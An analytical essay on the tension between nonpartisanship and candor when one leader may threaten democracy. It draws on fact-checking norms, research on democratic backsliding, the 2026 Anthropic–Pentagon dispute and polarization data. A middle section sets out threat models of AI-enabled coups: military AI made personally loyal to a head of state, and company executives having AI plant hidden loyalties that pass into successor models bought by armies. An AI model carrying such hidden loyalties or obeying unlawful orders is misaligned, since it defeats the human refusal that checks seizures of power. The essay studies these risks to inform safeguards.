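# Nonpartisanship and Candor When One Political Actor Is the Main Threat to Democracy

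## What is the conflict between being nonpartisan and being candid?

Researchers, journalists and charities commonly follow norms of nonpartisanship and candor when they write about threats to democracy. Being nonpartisan means not working for or against a party or candidate, and being candid means saying what one believes the evidence shows, including who is responsible. Writers can usually do both, but the norms conflict when a writer believes the evidence shows that one leader or party is mainly responsible. Many readers will then take a candid account for campaigning, while a writer who tries to sound neutral may leave out the main finding.

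A hypothetical research group studies how governments could use artificial intelligence (AI) to make their own removal harder. Its staff think one sitting leader is more likely than anyone else to try this. Before publishing, they must choose between two drafts of their central paragraph, and they believe everything in both. The drafts describe the same mechanism and propose the same safeguards, but one names the leader and the acts that worry the staff, while the other refers only to "a head of state".

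The nameless draft uses actor-neutral framing, which describes a danger by roles or mechanisms without naming a person or party. Writers on AI and power use this framing. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice, Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought imagined a head of state who pushes for government and military AI systems that are personally loyal to the leader. The leader can later cancel an election because those systems will break the law on the leader's behalf. The main story in *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours article on the same danger, is about a company called Apex AI. The article says its companies are made up and that its writers "don't have particular real-world actors in mind".

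If so, they are hiding nothing. Their story runs from 2029 to 2035, and nobody knows who will hold office then. The invented group's staff, however, do have somebody in mind. Actor-neutral framing makes writers less candid only when they are withholding a belief.

### Equal standards and equal results

Nonpartisanship concerns a group's aims. In *Protecting Democracy Is Not Partisan*, Protect Democracy, which brings lawsuits and promotes reforms, uses the term in its American legal sense, meaning that the group does not work for the success or failure of any party, or of a candidate because of their party. Its staff can still criticize what a party does. Protect Democracy distinguishes this from being "bipartisan", which means including both major parties as institutions, and concedes that its own work is not always bipartisan. The statement, undated but written after Joe Biden became president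 in 2021, identifies a faction of the Republican Party as the source of the primary threats to American democracy.

A Republican reader could fairly answer that any group can claim good motives. Outsiders cannot see those motives, but they can check whether the group treats like cases alike. Protect Democracy does offer some evidence of this, saying that it worked to limit presidential emergency powers under both Donald Trump and Biden.

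That is a claim to an equal standard, which means judging every actor by the same test, whatever the results. It differs from an equal result, which means giving each side the same amount of criticism or praise, whatever it has done. People use "fair" and "balanced" for both.

Suppose a fact-checker applies the same test to 100 statements from politicians of Party A and 100 from politicians of Party B, and finds that 30 of A's statements and 10 of B's are false. Under an equal standard, the checker publishes 30 corrections of A and 10 of B. To publish the same number for each party, the checker would have to drop 20 corrections of A or find 20 more faults in B's statements by holding them to a stricter test. Readers who see only those corrections will conclude that the two parties get things wrong equally often, when A does so three times as often as B.

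The checker who evens out the count creates false balance, which means presenting two sides as comparable when the evidence, judged by one standard, shows they are not. An even count is not always false balance. If the test had found 20 false statements on each side, 20 corrections of each would be right under either rule. Ashton Pittman, an editor at the Mississippi Free Press, wrote there in 2024 that the paper had checked about the same number of claims by the Republican and Democratic candidates for governor in 2023, and called this a coincidence. If one candidate had made dubious claims at ten times the other's rate, Pittman wrote, the paper would have published more checks of that candidate.

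Pittman compared this with a recollection by Alicia Montgomery, a former editor at the American broadcaster NPR. At a meeting in 2016, editors were advised to match any coverage of a lie by Trump with a story about a lie by Hillary Clinton. A colleague asked what to do if one candidate lied more, and nobody answered. This is one person's memory, recounted eight years later, but it is a very clear example of the equal-result rule.

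Professional codes lean toward the equal standard, though not always consistently. Signatories to the International Fact-Checking Network's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* promise to use the same standard for every fact check and not to concentrate their checking on any one side. A checker who publishes all 200 verdicts easily keeps both promises, but one who publishes only the 40 corrections, as a busy newsroom might, will seem to spend three quarters of the effort on one party. The detailed criteria forbid only *undue* concentration and let the checker consider how far a claim has spread and how much it matters. Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, similarly requires "due impartiality", which does not mean equal time for every view. Muller (2024), in *‘Suicide for democracy.’ What is ‘bothsidesism’*, asks reporters to give each side equal consideration, and then whatever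 treatment the facts support. His example is the presidential debate of September 2024, in which CNN counted at least 33 false claims by Trump and one by Kamala Harris.

The standard must actually be equal. A partisan could have biased the selection of the 200 statements or the test used to judge them. If the checker had taken 300 statements from A and 100 from B, and 10% of each group were false, the count would still be 30 to 10, even though A and B were equally accurate.

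Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, tried to address the suspicion that the people who judge misinformation are biased. They used Community Notes, a program on the social network X in which users attach notes to posts they think are misleading. A note counts as helpful only when users who normally disagree with one another rate it helpful. Of 19,569 helpful notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024, 13,658 were on posts by Republicans and 5,911 on posts by Democrats, a ratio of 2.3 to one. Democrats had the larger share of a random sample of posts, so the difference was not due to Republicans posting more.

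So one rule, applied by a mixed crowd, did give unequal results. The finding is weaker than the invented example because users choose which posts to write notes on, and nobody checked every post in equal batches from each party. It also concerns misleading posts, and the fact that a party's supporters share more of them doesn't by itself make the party more likely to cancel an election.

Candor concerns how people report a judgment after they have made it. A checker can run a fair test, find 30 false statements by one party and 10 by the other, and then write only that "both parties made false statements". That is true but omits the main finding. Candor does not require certainty, so the research group could write that it thinks this leader is the most likely to misuse AI but is not very sure. Candor also does not make the judgment fair, since a partisan can sincerely report the result of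 a biased test.

### Why elected leaders are the hard case

Democratic backsliding is the weakening of elections, rights or checks on power by those who hold office. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls a common form of this "executive aggrandizement", in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one through legal channels, such as referendums, new statutes, and courts or legislatures that their supporters control. Because a vote or lawful decree backs each change, the leader can present it as the will of the people. In Ecuador, 82 percent of voters backed President Rafael Correa's proposal to elect a constitutional assembly, and Correa then convinced the assembly to force Congress into permanent recess. Svolik (2019), in *Polarization versus Democracy*, examined countries that the monitoring group Freedom House had downgraded between 1973 and 2018, and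 found that takeovers by elected incumbents accounted for four out of every five democratic breakdowns since the 2000s.

An elected leader accused of democratic backsliding is also a lawful competitor, with millions of voters and a party that plans to run again, so anything a researcher writes about that leader's conduct is unavoidably about one of the contestants. Condemning a military coup does not mean taking a side in an election, because the general who leads it is not on the ballot. Many elected leaders accused of backsliding are also popular. Svolik notes that Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey typically led their main rivals by double digits, even allowing for some manipulation of the figures.

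Waiting for clear proof does little to resolve the conflict, because a single step rarely breaks a core democratic principle outright. Freedom House downgraded Hungary to "Partly Free" only in 2019, after Orbán had already governed for two terms, and it labeled Turkey "Not Free" in 2018, when Erdoğan had been in power for more than a decade. A warning early enough to be useful will therefore rest on evidence that the leader's supporters can still dispute in good faith.

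They may also have other reasons to dispute it. When Svolik and his collaborators asked Americans to choose between hypothetical candidates, supporters of both major parties were more lenient toward an undemocratic candidate from their own side. In Democracy Paradox's *Milan Svolik Asks*, a March 2026 podcast interview, Svolik added that most people seem to recognize undemocratic acts but accept them in exchange for other things they want. The host said that each American side defends its own gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favor a party, as protection against the other. A party can use a warning that its opponent is the danger to excuse its own undemocratic acts.

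### Is it true, should anyone say it, and who?

Arguments about naming a leader as a threat to democracy tend to treat three questions as one: whether the threat is in fact one-sided, whether anyone should say so if it is, and who should say it.

Whether the threat is one-sided depends on what each party's leaders have done to courts, elections and the press, and on what they are in a position to do next. In the American debate, the leader at issue is President Trump. In *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, Carrier and Carothers (2025) judged in August 2025 that the administration's program fit the pattern of executive aggrandizement. They found that it was moving faster than most of the seven foreign cases they compared it with, but that the damage was not yet as severe as in most of those countries. They also reported that some scholars and observers thought the United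 States had already slipped into a regime that mixes elections with authoritarian rule, while others thought its institutions were proving largely resilient.

Whether to say publicly that one party is the main threat to democracy depends on the consequences of saying it and on the speaker's duties, so the parties' records cannot settle the question. Someone can be convinced that the threat is one-sided and still think that a public accusation would do more harm than good. Someone else may think both parties are equally dangerous and want to name those responsible publicly.

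Whether an organization should publicly call a leader the main threat to democracy depends on its job. A newspaper, a group that sues governments, a charity that US tax law bars from supporting or opposing candidates, and an AI company with government contracts might all believe this about the same leader. That does not mean that all of them should publish it, or that none should.

The director of the invented research group may reason that the group would lose its access to officials if it named the leader, and drift from there to the view that the danger must be about equal on all sides, which doesn't follow. A younger colleague who is sure that the danger is one-sided may think it obvious that the group should be the one to announce it, but that doesn't follow either.

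The best reason for restraint is that a warning works only on people who believe the person giving it. Hwayong Shin, a political scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, uses the term "truth-balance dilemma" for the choice between correcting the side that errs more and keeping credibility by correcting both equally. Her experiments found that correcting mostly one party lowered a source's credibility with part of the audience, according to the abstract in WashU's *Post-Doc Hwayong Shin Publishes New Article in Journal Political Communication*. If a nonpartisan group names a leader as a threat to democracy and that leader's own voters stop listening, the group may have lost the people best placed to stop the leader.

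The best reason for candor is that people can guard only against a danger they can recognize, and a warning about heads of state in general gives voters, officials and engineers little idea where to look. Such a warning also gives the most likely offender the same standing as everyone else. The historian Timothy Snyder, quoted by Muller, makes this complaint about journalists who always look for the middle. Protect Democracy similarly argues that if a Democrat robs a bank, nobody needs to find a Republican bank robber before taking action.

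## Why does AI tie the question to whoever holds power?

AI-enabled entrenchment is the use of AI by those in power to make themselves harder to remove, up to an outright seizure of power. Warnings about it tend to focus on whoever is in office, only partly because of that person's behavior. Another reason is that one of the main ways AI could help someone take over a country is available mostly to people who already command its officials and soldiers.

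### How AI could replace the people who might refuse

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar begin their argument with the observation that even dictators depend on other people, who can refuse to cooperate. During South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, several military commanders refused orders. According to Forethought's 2026 post *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, they probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

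AI could remove this check in three steps. First, a government replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems, perhaps for ordinary reasons such as improving services or keeping up with a rival army that is also automating. The leader then presses for those systems to be personally loyal, as in Hadshar's example of the canceled election. Nobody has to be plotting anything at this stage. In one of the authors' scenarios, developers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state but, in the rush to deploy them, never settle which comes first. Finally, the leader gives an illegal order, and no human remains in the chain of command to refuse it.

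The leader would not need to control every robot. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army stood aside. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that 10% of the systems could be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis.

Cheap AI labor could help a leader in less dramatic ways than replacing the army with robots, which no country has done. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. For example, a tax office might be allowed to audit anyone but have only enough inspectors to check one return in a hundred. With AI, it could audit every donor to the opposition without auditing anyone else more often. Each audit might be lawful, and the errors it found might be real. Davidson and his coauthors call this selective enforcement, and they expect cheap AI labor to expand surveillance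 as well. According to the 2026 post, a government with both could prosecute its political enemies on an unprecedented scale.

Company heads would more likely rely on secrecy, since no army would knowingly buy weapons that obey a supplier's boss. A chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI could order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors, until a military bought one.

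Presidents and AI company executives could gain from having the strongest models to themselves. If one model were far better than any other at strategy or hacking, a president could use it to find weak points in a constitution, or an executive could use it to break into military systems. A president could demand exclusive access on grounds of national security, and an executive could keep the best model inside the company.

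### Why openly loyal AI favors the incumbent

A president has ways to gain control of military AI that an opposition leader lacks, however ruthless. As commander in chief, a president can openly ask for the military's AI to obey the president. Davidson told AXRP that under current US law it might be completely legal to program military robots to follow that one person's instructions. The Forethought post adds that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and that the government could rescind it at any time. A president can also cite a war or an emergency to speed up the purchase of military AI.

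The advantage belongs to the office. Kamala Harris would have had it if she had won in 2024, and whoever takes office in January 2029 will have it next. Even a writer who thought all politicians equally ruthless would have reason to watch the sitting president most closely. A writer who thinks this president is unusually willing to break rules has a second reason, and the president's supporters may hear only the second reason.

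All of this is a forecast. In April 2025 the authors wrote that each of these dangers depended on AI much more advanced than anything then available, and nobody has yet carried out a coup this way. History gives the argument some indirect support. Davidson pointed out that mature democracies rarely suffer military coups, while elected leaders in Venezuela and Hungary removed checks on their own power without AI. That fits Svolik's finding that elected incumbents were responsible for most recent democratic breakdowns.

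### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department made the argument more concrete in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a contract for classified work with the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Officials under Joe Biden first negotiated the contract, and the Trump administration expanded it in July 2025. The contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that find and kill targets with no human involved. The department later insisted on the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to give up either limit.

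In February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, as Deseret News (2026) reported, and said he would designate it a supply chain risk. That label lets the Pentagon remove a company's products from its systems and bar contractors from using them in defense work. The formal notice followed on March 4, and Rosen (2026) called the step unprecedented against an American company.

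The government argues that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military operates within the law. Officials also worried that Anthropic might withdraw Claude during an operation, or that its limits would apply to the military through other contractors who had built on Claude.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration and helped draft its AI Action Plan, took these worries seriously. In *Clawed*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he agreed that the military probably should not accept policy limits from a private company. He also thought the administration was probably right to see Anthropic as a political enemy. But the administration had reviewed the terms in 2025 and accepted them. If it had changed its mind, Ball argued, it could have canceled the contract and announced that it would sign no others like it.

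Hegseth had instead said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Ball doubted that Hegseth had this power, but read the statement as a threat to cut Anthropic off from chips, cloud computing and several of its largest investors. He called this "corporate murder" and an attack on private property, a principle he said was especially dear to conservatives. He also noted that the government had not given the label to Chinese AI providers such as DeepSeek.

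Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’* identifies Ball as a Republican, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as coming from the other party. He wrote that American political elites of both parties had shown the same failing for much of his life. He has since announced, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he is joining one of Anthropic's main competitors.

Courts have split over Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California found it to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She wrote that the government acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it.

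On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a parallel designation under a different rule. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly, and that Lin's ruling was still in effect. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. In November, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full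 court would probably take the case.

### Early access and the June export controls

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for AI models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order's stated aims are to strengthen national cyber defenses and avoid burdensome regulation. Under one clause, nothing in the order authorizes mandatory licensing.

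Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because the directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, the company disabled both models for everyone.

The two sides disagree about why this happened. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details. Officials had told the company about one narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which in Anthropic's view exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a clear process set by statute.

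Officials believed that findings from Amazon proved there was a security problem. A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ...", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the administration publicly blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness".

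The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a joint review. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to three conditions. It would search for its own security flaws, report malicious use, and coordinate future launches with the government.

Ball said he could not tell whether the controls were "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Lawfare means using legal powers to hurt an opponent. Other observers thought Anthropic had brought the controls on itself. The company had said Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly, and cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus remarked that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition. Kahn (2026) reported both reactions in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

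The administration's pressure also affected Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which confirmed on June 26 that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group the government had vetted, according to RANE (2026). On the same day, Ball argued in Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the voluntary program had become an involuntary licensing system, and that nobody, including the administration, knew how to get a license. Critics with very different politics agreed that the program was in effect a licensing system. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called it "a licensing system in disguise", and the progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only".

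None of this shows that the administration was trying to entrench itself. The pressure on OpenAI suggests that the June controls were more than revenge on one company, and Anthropic itself had called the underlying model dangerous. The evidence of punishment is stronger in the Pentagon dispute, where a judge found that the government was punishing the company, though an appeals court upheld the parallel designation. The events do show how much power a president has over AI companies without any new law. In five months, one administration blacklisted a leading developer, made it withdraw its best models, and influenced who could use a competitor's next release.

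They also show that limiting the government does not always help democracy. Anthropic's two limits cover surveillance and weapons that need no soldiers, both of which would matter a great deal to a leader who wanted to stay in power unlawfully. But if Anthropic decides what the military may do, some power passes to an unelected chief executive, and Davidson and his coauthors count the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to stage a coup.

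Early access has a similar problem. The paper recommends that companies share their strongest models with several independent parties, and a 30-day preview does let someone outside the company use a new model. But the order gives this access to executive agencies, and gives Congress and the courts no role.

### Is the most visible threat also the largest?

These events make Trump the obvious person for an American reader to think of. The public knows about them partly because presidents issue orders openly and judges write opinions about those orders. A company's chief executive building hidden loyalties into a model would leave no such record, so the amount of news about each danger is a poor guide to its size.

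Asked for the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said 10% and called the number "very made up". He reached it mostly by discussing what company executives might do, then wondered whether it should be higher because a president might act instead. He was unsure that the company route would work at all, since a hidden loyalty would have to spread through hundreds of different military systems and get past the military's own security checks.

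AI is probably more likely to entrench a ruler in some other countries than in the United States. Davidson thought the risk was very large in China and Russia, because their rulers have already removed most of the checks that an American president would still have to overcome. He still considered the United States the most important case. One reason, according to Forethought, is that whoever seized the country with the most advanced AI might go on to dominate the rest of the world.

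The strongest forms of the danger may also arrive under a later president, of either party. Trump's term ends in January 2029. In April 2025, Davidson and his coauthors noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within "5 or 10 years", or between 2030 and 2035. AI has advanced quickly since then, and by June 2026 the government was treating one model's hacking abilities as a matter of national security, so it may happen sooner.

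Invented numbers can illustrate how much depends on this timing. Suppose that once AI is capable enough, the present president has a 2% chance each year of using it to entrench himself, ten times the 0.2% chance for any later president. About two years of this term remain, and the next two terms last eight years. The table adds up the yearly chances.

| When AI becomes capable enough (invented) | Risk from the present president | Risk from later presidents, 2029–2036 | Present president's share |
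|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 4% | 1.6% | 71% |
| July 2028 | 1% | 1.6% | 38% |
| January 2029 | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |

If capable AI arrives at the start of 2027, a warning that names the present leader covers most of the risk from presidents. If it arrives in mid-2028, the same warning covers little more than a third of that risk, even though no later president is nearly as dangerous in any one year. If it arrives in 2029, the warning covers none of it, and safeguards built around that leader would lapse just when they were needed.

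Counting company leaders lowers the president's share further. If they add 3% over the same ten years, the total for January 2027 rises from 5.6% to 8.6%, and the president's 4% is less than half of it.

The table could also understate the present leader's importance. He might stay in office past 2029, or hand over to an ally who is just as willing, and then the 2% rate would apply to more of the years. His acts might also make his successors more dangerous. Suppose the precedents he set raised their yearly chance from 0.2% to 0.5%. The risk over their eight years would then be 4% instead of 1.6%, and his acts would have caused the extra 2.4 points even if capable AI arrived only after he had left. A writer worried about this has good reason to name the acts, such as the removal of a limit on surveillance, because a warning about the man alone would be out of date once his term ended.

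The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections of November 2026 is evidence that voters can still take power away from the president's party, which counts against any claim that entrenchment has already succeeded. It should also increase scrutiny. The Forethought post argued before the vote that a Congress under the opposing party would have more incentive to oversee the government's use of AI. Members can also attach rules on AI to the bills Congress has to pass every year for the military and the intelligence agencies. But the president still commands the military and can veto bills, and the powers he used against Anthropic did not depend on a friendly Congress.

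In the example, suppose closer oversight halved the present president's yearly chance to 1% and changed nothing else. His share in the January 2027 case would fall from 71% to 56%, and naming him would cover less of the danger than it did before the election. A law that halved the chance for every president would instead cut the total from 5.6% to 2.8% and leave his share at 71%.

Such a law would also bind a Democrat who won in 2028, which gives Republicans their own reason to vote for it. Davidson and his coauthors argue more generally that as long as nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful leaders have an interest in making it hard to do.

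## Have the two American parties departed equally from democratic norms?

A writer who names one party as the greater danger has to decide which party that is, while legislators can limit every president without deciding. American scholars have mostly debated this question in terms of asymmetric polarization, the finding that one party has moved further than the other from the center or from shared rules. Those are separate findings, because a party can move a long way on taxes and still hand over power when it loses an election. Much of the best-known evidence covers only policy.

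### Mann and Ornstein's charge

Political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in *Off Center* (2005) that Republicans had moved far to the right of the public. The idea reached a wider audience in April 2012, when Thomas Mann and Norman Ornstein published "Let's Just Say It" in the Washington Post, followed by a book, *It's Even Worse Than It Looks*. In the article, they called the Republican Party an "insurgent outlier" that was ideologically extreme, scornful of compromise and dismissive of its opponents' legitimacy.

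Mann worked at the Brookings Institution and Ornstein at the conservative American Enterprise Institute. Both had reputations as centrists, although Weintraub (2013) pointed out in *Let's face it, the Republicans are the problem* that both were Democrats. Mann told Lieberman (2012), in *Does journalistic 'balance' hurt America?*, that they had built up "some capital" over four decades of nonpartisan analysis and were now spending part of it. He denied that they had become partisan.

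They also blamed the press for preferring symmetrical coverage, writing that "a balanced treatment of an unbalanced phenomenon distorts reality" (quoted in The Teeming Brain's *It's the Republicans' fault, seriously*, 2012). In a 2014 speech, Mann extended the charge to fellow political scientists, saying that avoiding research that might produce "unbalanced" results was a disservice to the public (covered in American University's *GOP Most Responsible for Political Dysfunction*).

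Democrats were delighted. The office of Steny Hoyer, then the second-ranking House Democrat, circulated the article under the heading *Couldn't Have Said It Better Ourselves*. *The Beltway Continues to Ignore GOP Radicalism*, published in The Nation, praised the article and attacked a Politico piece that had blamed both parties.

Don Wolfensberger, a former staff director of the House Rules Committee, replied in the Wilson Center's *In Blaming Republicans, Authors Miss the Point*. He agreed that Congress was failing at basic tasks but said Democrats had struggled just as much with budgets when they held the majority. Democrats had also promised to restore "regular order", the procedures that guarantee deliberation and fairness in committees and on the floor, and had mostly failed. Mann and Ornstein had admitted this in 2008 but excused it by pointing to Republican obstruction. Wolfensberger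 called that "situational procedurism", in effect accusing them of applying an unequal standard.

Matthew Nisbet, who studies political communication, raised a different objection in Big Think's *The Trouble with Mann & Ornstein's “The Republicans Are the Problem” Frame*. He agreed that Republicans deserved most of the blame and that journalists should avoid false balance. But he worried that liberals who directed all their anger at the other side would overlook their own smaller contributions to the problem. Since the early 2000s, he wrote, liberals had built their own billionaire donor networks and partisan echo chambers.

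Most of what they described in 2012 was obstruction. The examples Mann gave Lieberman included refusing to negotiate with President Barack Obama, routinely using the filibuster to block Senate majorities, and threatening a default on the national debt. He accepted that a party may legitimately propose radical change. These tactics made governing much harder, but the opposition was using powers it lawfully held, and none of the tactics kept an election winner out of office.

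### What roll-call votes can show

The main statistical evidence came from NOMINATE, a method that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal began developing in the early 1980s. It uses roll-call votes to place members of Congress on a line from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The more often two members vote together, the closer their scores are, so nobody has to judge how liberal any particular bill is.

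The method compares members who never served together through colleagues who served with both. In a 2012 post reprinted in Voteview Blog's *More on Assymmetric Polarization* (2015), Nolan McCarty, Poole, Rosenthal and Chris Hare gave the example that if Senator George McGovern was more liberal than Patrick Leahy, and Leahy was more liberal than Max Baucus, then McGovern was more liberal than Baucus. This works only if Leahy's views stayed fairly stable, and they reported that most members change little over their careers.

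Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from 1977 to 2013, shows what they think happened. His score moved slightly toward the center, from 0.348 to 0.241. In his first term, 22 Republican senators were more moderate than he was, but by 2011 only four were, because almost every new group of Republicans had been more conservative than Lugar.

Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* (2014, updated 2022) gives average scores for the House.

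| House members | 1971–72 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| All Republicans | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| All Democrats | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Southern Democrats | −0.14 | −0.38 |
| Other Democrats | −0.39 | −0.38 |

Republicans moved almost four times as far right as Democrats moved left. Democrats outside the South hardly moved, and the party's average shifted because it lost its conservative Southerners. Voteview Blog's *An Update on House and Senate Polarization* (2015) dates the Republican shift to after 1976 and shows Northern and Southern House Republicans moving right together, so the South does not explain that shift in the same way.

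Poole's team checked whether the method had created the pattern. Republicans moved further than Democrats whether the team started the calculation from random positions, used a different scaling technique, or scored each Congress separately before combining the results.

But all these checks used the same votes, and party leaders decide what comes to a vote. LegBranch's *Left or Right?* (2015) cites Laurel Harbridge's finding that more than 70% of roll calls in 1974 were on bills with substantial support from both parties, compared with 27% in 1995. Leaders who schedule more divisive votes can make the parties look further apart even if no legislator's views have changed.

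The method also doesn't measure how far a bill goes. The Bulwark's *The Mismeasure of Ideology* compares a bill to abolish the income tax with a bill to cut it by one percent. If every Republican votes for either bill and every Democrat votes against it, NOMINATE treats the two votes the same.

Other measures produce different results. In Good Authority's *Are Republicans really driving congressional polarization?*, political scientist L.J. Zigerell compared NOMINATE with scores that Adam Bonica derived from campaign donations. Bonica linked legislators from different periods through donors who had given to both. On his scores, congressional Democrats have moved left since 1980 slightly more than Republicans have moved right. Michael Bailey's scores, which link politicians through their positions on the same questions, such as a particular Supreme Court decision, also did not show Republicans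 moving further than Democrats. Zigerell did not think any of the three methods was best for every purpose.

Some of the scores for individuals are wrong. *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress* (Fowler and Lewis, 2026) examines members who vote against their own party's bills because the bills do not go far enough. A standard model treats such votes as a sign of moderation. It ranked the "Squad", six outspoken left-wing House Democrats, between 56th and 187th most liberal in 2021–22. After a correction for protest votes, the Squad were six of the seven most liberal members. Republicans who had opposed Kevin McCarthy's bid to become Speaker also scored as more conservative. The correction made the overall growth in polarization look larger, but it doesn't show which party caused more of it.

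Republicans' voting records have clearly moved further than Democrats', but it is less certain that their views have. Neither shift would show that the party had turned against democratic rules. In May 2021 House Republicans removed Liz Cheney from their leadership after she condemned Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election. They replaced her with Elise Stefanik, who had voted to reject Pennsylvania's electoral votes. Stefanik was the more moderate of the two on policy. By FiveThirtyEight's count, she had voted with Trump's position about 78% of the time, compared with about 93% for Cheney.

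Policy may still help explain why a party bends the rules. In *Asymmetric Politics* (2016), Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins described the Republican Party as the vehicle of an ideological movement and the Democratic Party as a coalition of groups with particular policy demands. Republican leaders therefore have more to fear from supporters who see any compromise as betrayal. Hacker and Pierson argued in *Let Them Eat Tweets* (2020) that Republican leaders had an unpopular economic program favoring the rich, so they relied increasingly on cultural resentment and on ways to hold power without a majority. Both accounts of motive are plausible, but showing that a party has broken democratic rules requires evidence of what its leaders did.

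### Voters did not follow the same path

A June 2014 Pew survey seemed to show that Democrats had moved further from the center than Republicans. The share of Democrats with mostly or consistently liberal views had risen from 30% in 1994 to 56%, while the share of Republicans with mostly or consistently conservative views had risen only from 45% to 53%. Pew's president, Alan Murray, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the study undermined the idea of asymmetric polarization. In *A revealing look at ideology in politics*, the conservative columnist Wingfield (2014) concluded that Republicans were only catching up with the Democrats' lack of centrism.

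Mann answered in Brookings' *Asymmetrical Polarization Undermined?* that he and Ornstein had written mainly about members of Congress and activists. He also pointed to signs of asymmetry among voters, such as the greater hostility of consistent conservatives toward the other party.

Pew Research Center's *Which party is more to blame for political polarization?* concludes that the answer depends on the measure. Republicans were unusually conservative in 1994, moved toward the center by 2004, and then turned sharply right. The whole country also became more accepting of homosexuality and immigration, which made Democrats look more liberal on Pew's scale. More Republicans than Democrats called the other party's policies a threat to the nation (36% to 27%), but a Democrat was president at the time, and Pew had no earlier figures for comparison.

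### Is "polarization" a falsely neutral word?

In *It's Not Polarization; It's the Radicalization of the Political Right*, a 2026 article, the social scientist Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam objects even to the term "asymmetric polarization." He argues that "polarization" implies two sides that change equally, move apart in their opinions and repel each other, and he thinks none of this fits. In his view, the right has changed much more than its opponents, and the important change is in its attitude to democratic rules. Its opponents have not moved to the other extreme, and in Europe mainstream parties have often copied the radical right's policies.

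In KUAF's *Scholar argues 'polarization' is the wrong word for U.S. politics* (2026), the scholar said "polarization" is a comfortable term for journalists, and for academics whose funding politicians may partly control, because it lets them describe a conflict without taking a position. He prefers "radicalization", meaning a movement toward exclusionary and antidemocratic commitments. Its signs include treating opponents and election officials as illegitimate, capturing courts and other institutions, and tolerating political violence.

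The choice of word affects the remedy. If the problem is mutual dislike, dialogue between the parties might help. Kleinfeld (2023), in *Polarization, Democracy, and Political Violence in the United States*, reviewed experiments that made people feel warmer toward the other party, but they remained just as willing to support candidates from their own party who suppressed votes or broke other democratic rules.

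Kleinfeld also found in 2023 that dislike was fairly equal across the parties, while political violence came "overwhelmingly from the right". In September 2025 Daniel Byman and Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that left-wing attacks and plots had outnumbered far-right ones in the first half of that year, for the first time in three decades. The numbers were very small, and right-wing attackers had killed far more people over the previous ten years, but Kleinfeld's claim about violence needs regular checking.

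Left-wing governments are a good test of Törnberg's argument, and he discusses Venezuela under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro, Ecuador under Rafael Correa, and Bolivia under Evo Morales. He writes that scholars mostly described these as cases of left-wing authoritarianism or populism and did not make polarization their main diagnosis. If scholars named the left when it was responsible, they should apply the same standard to the right.

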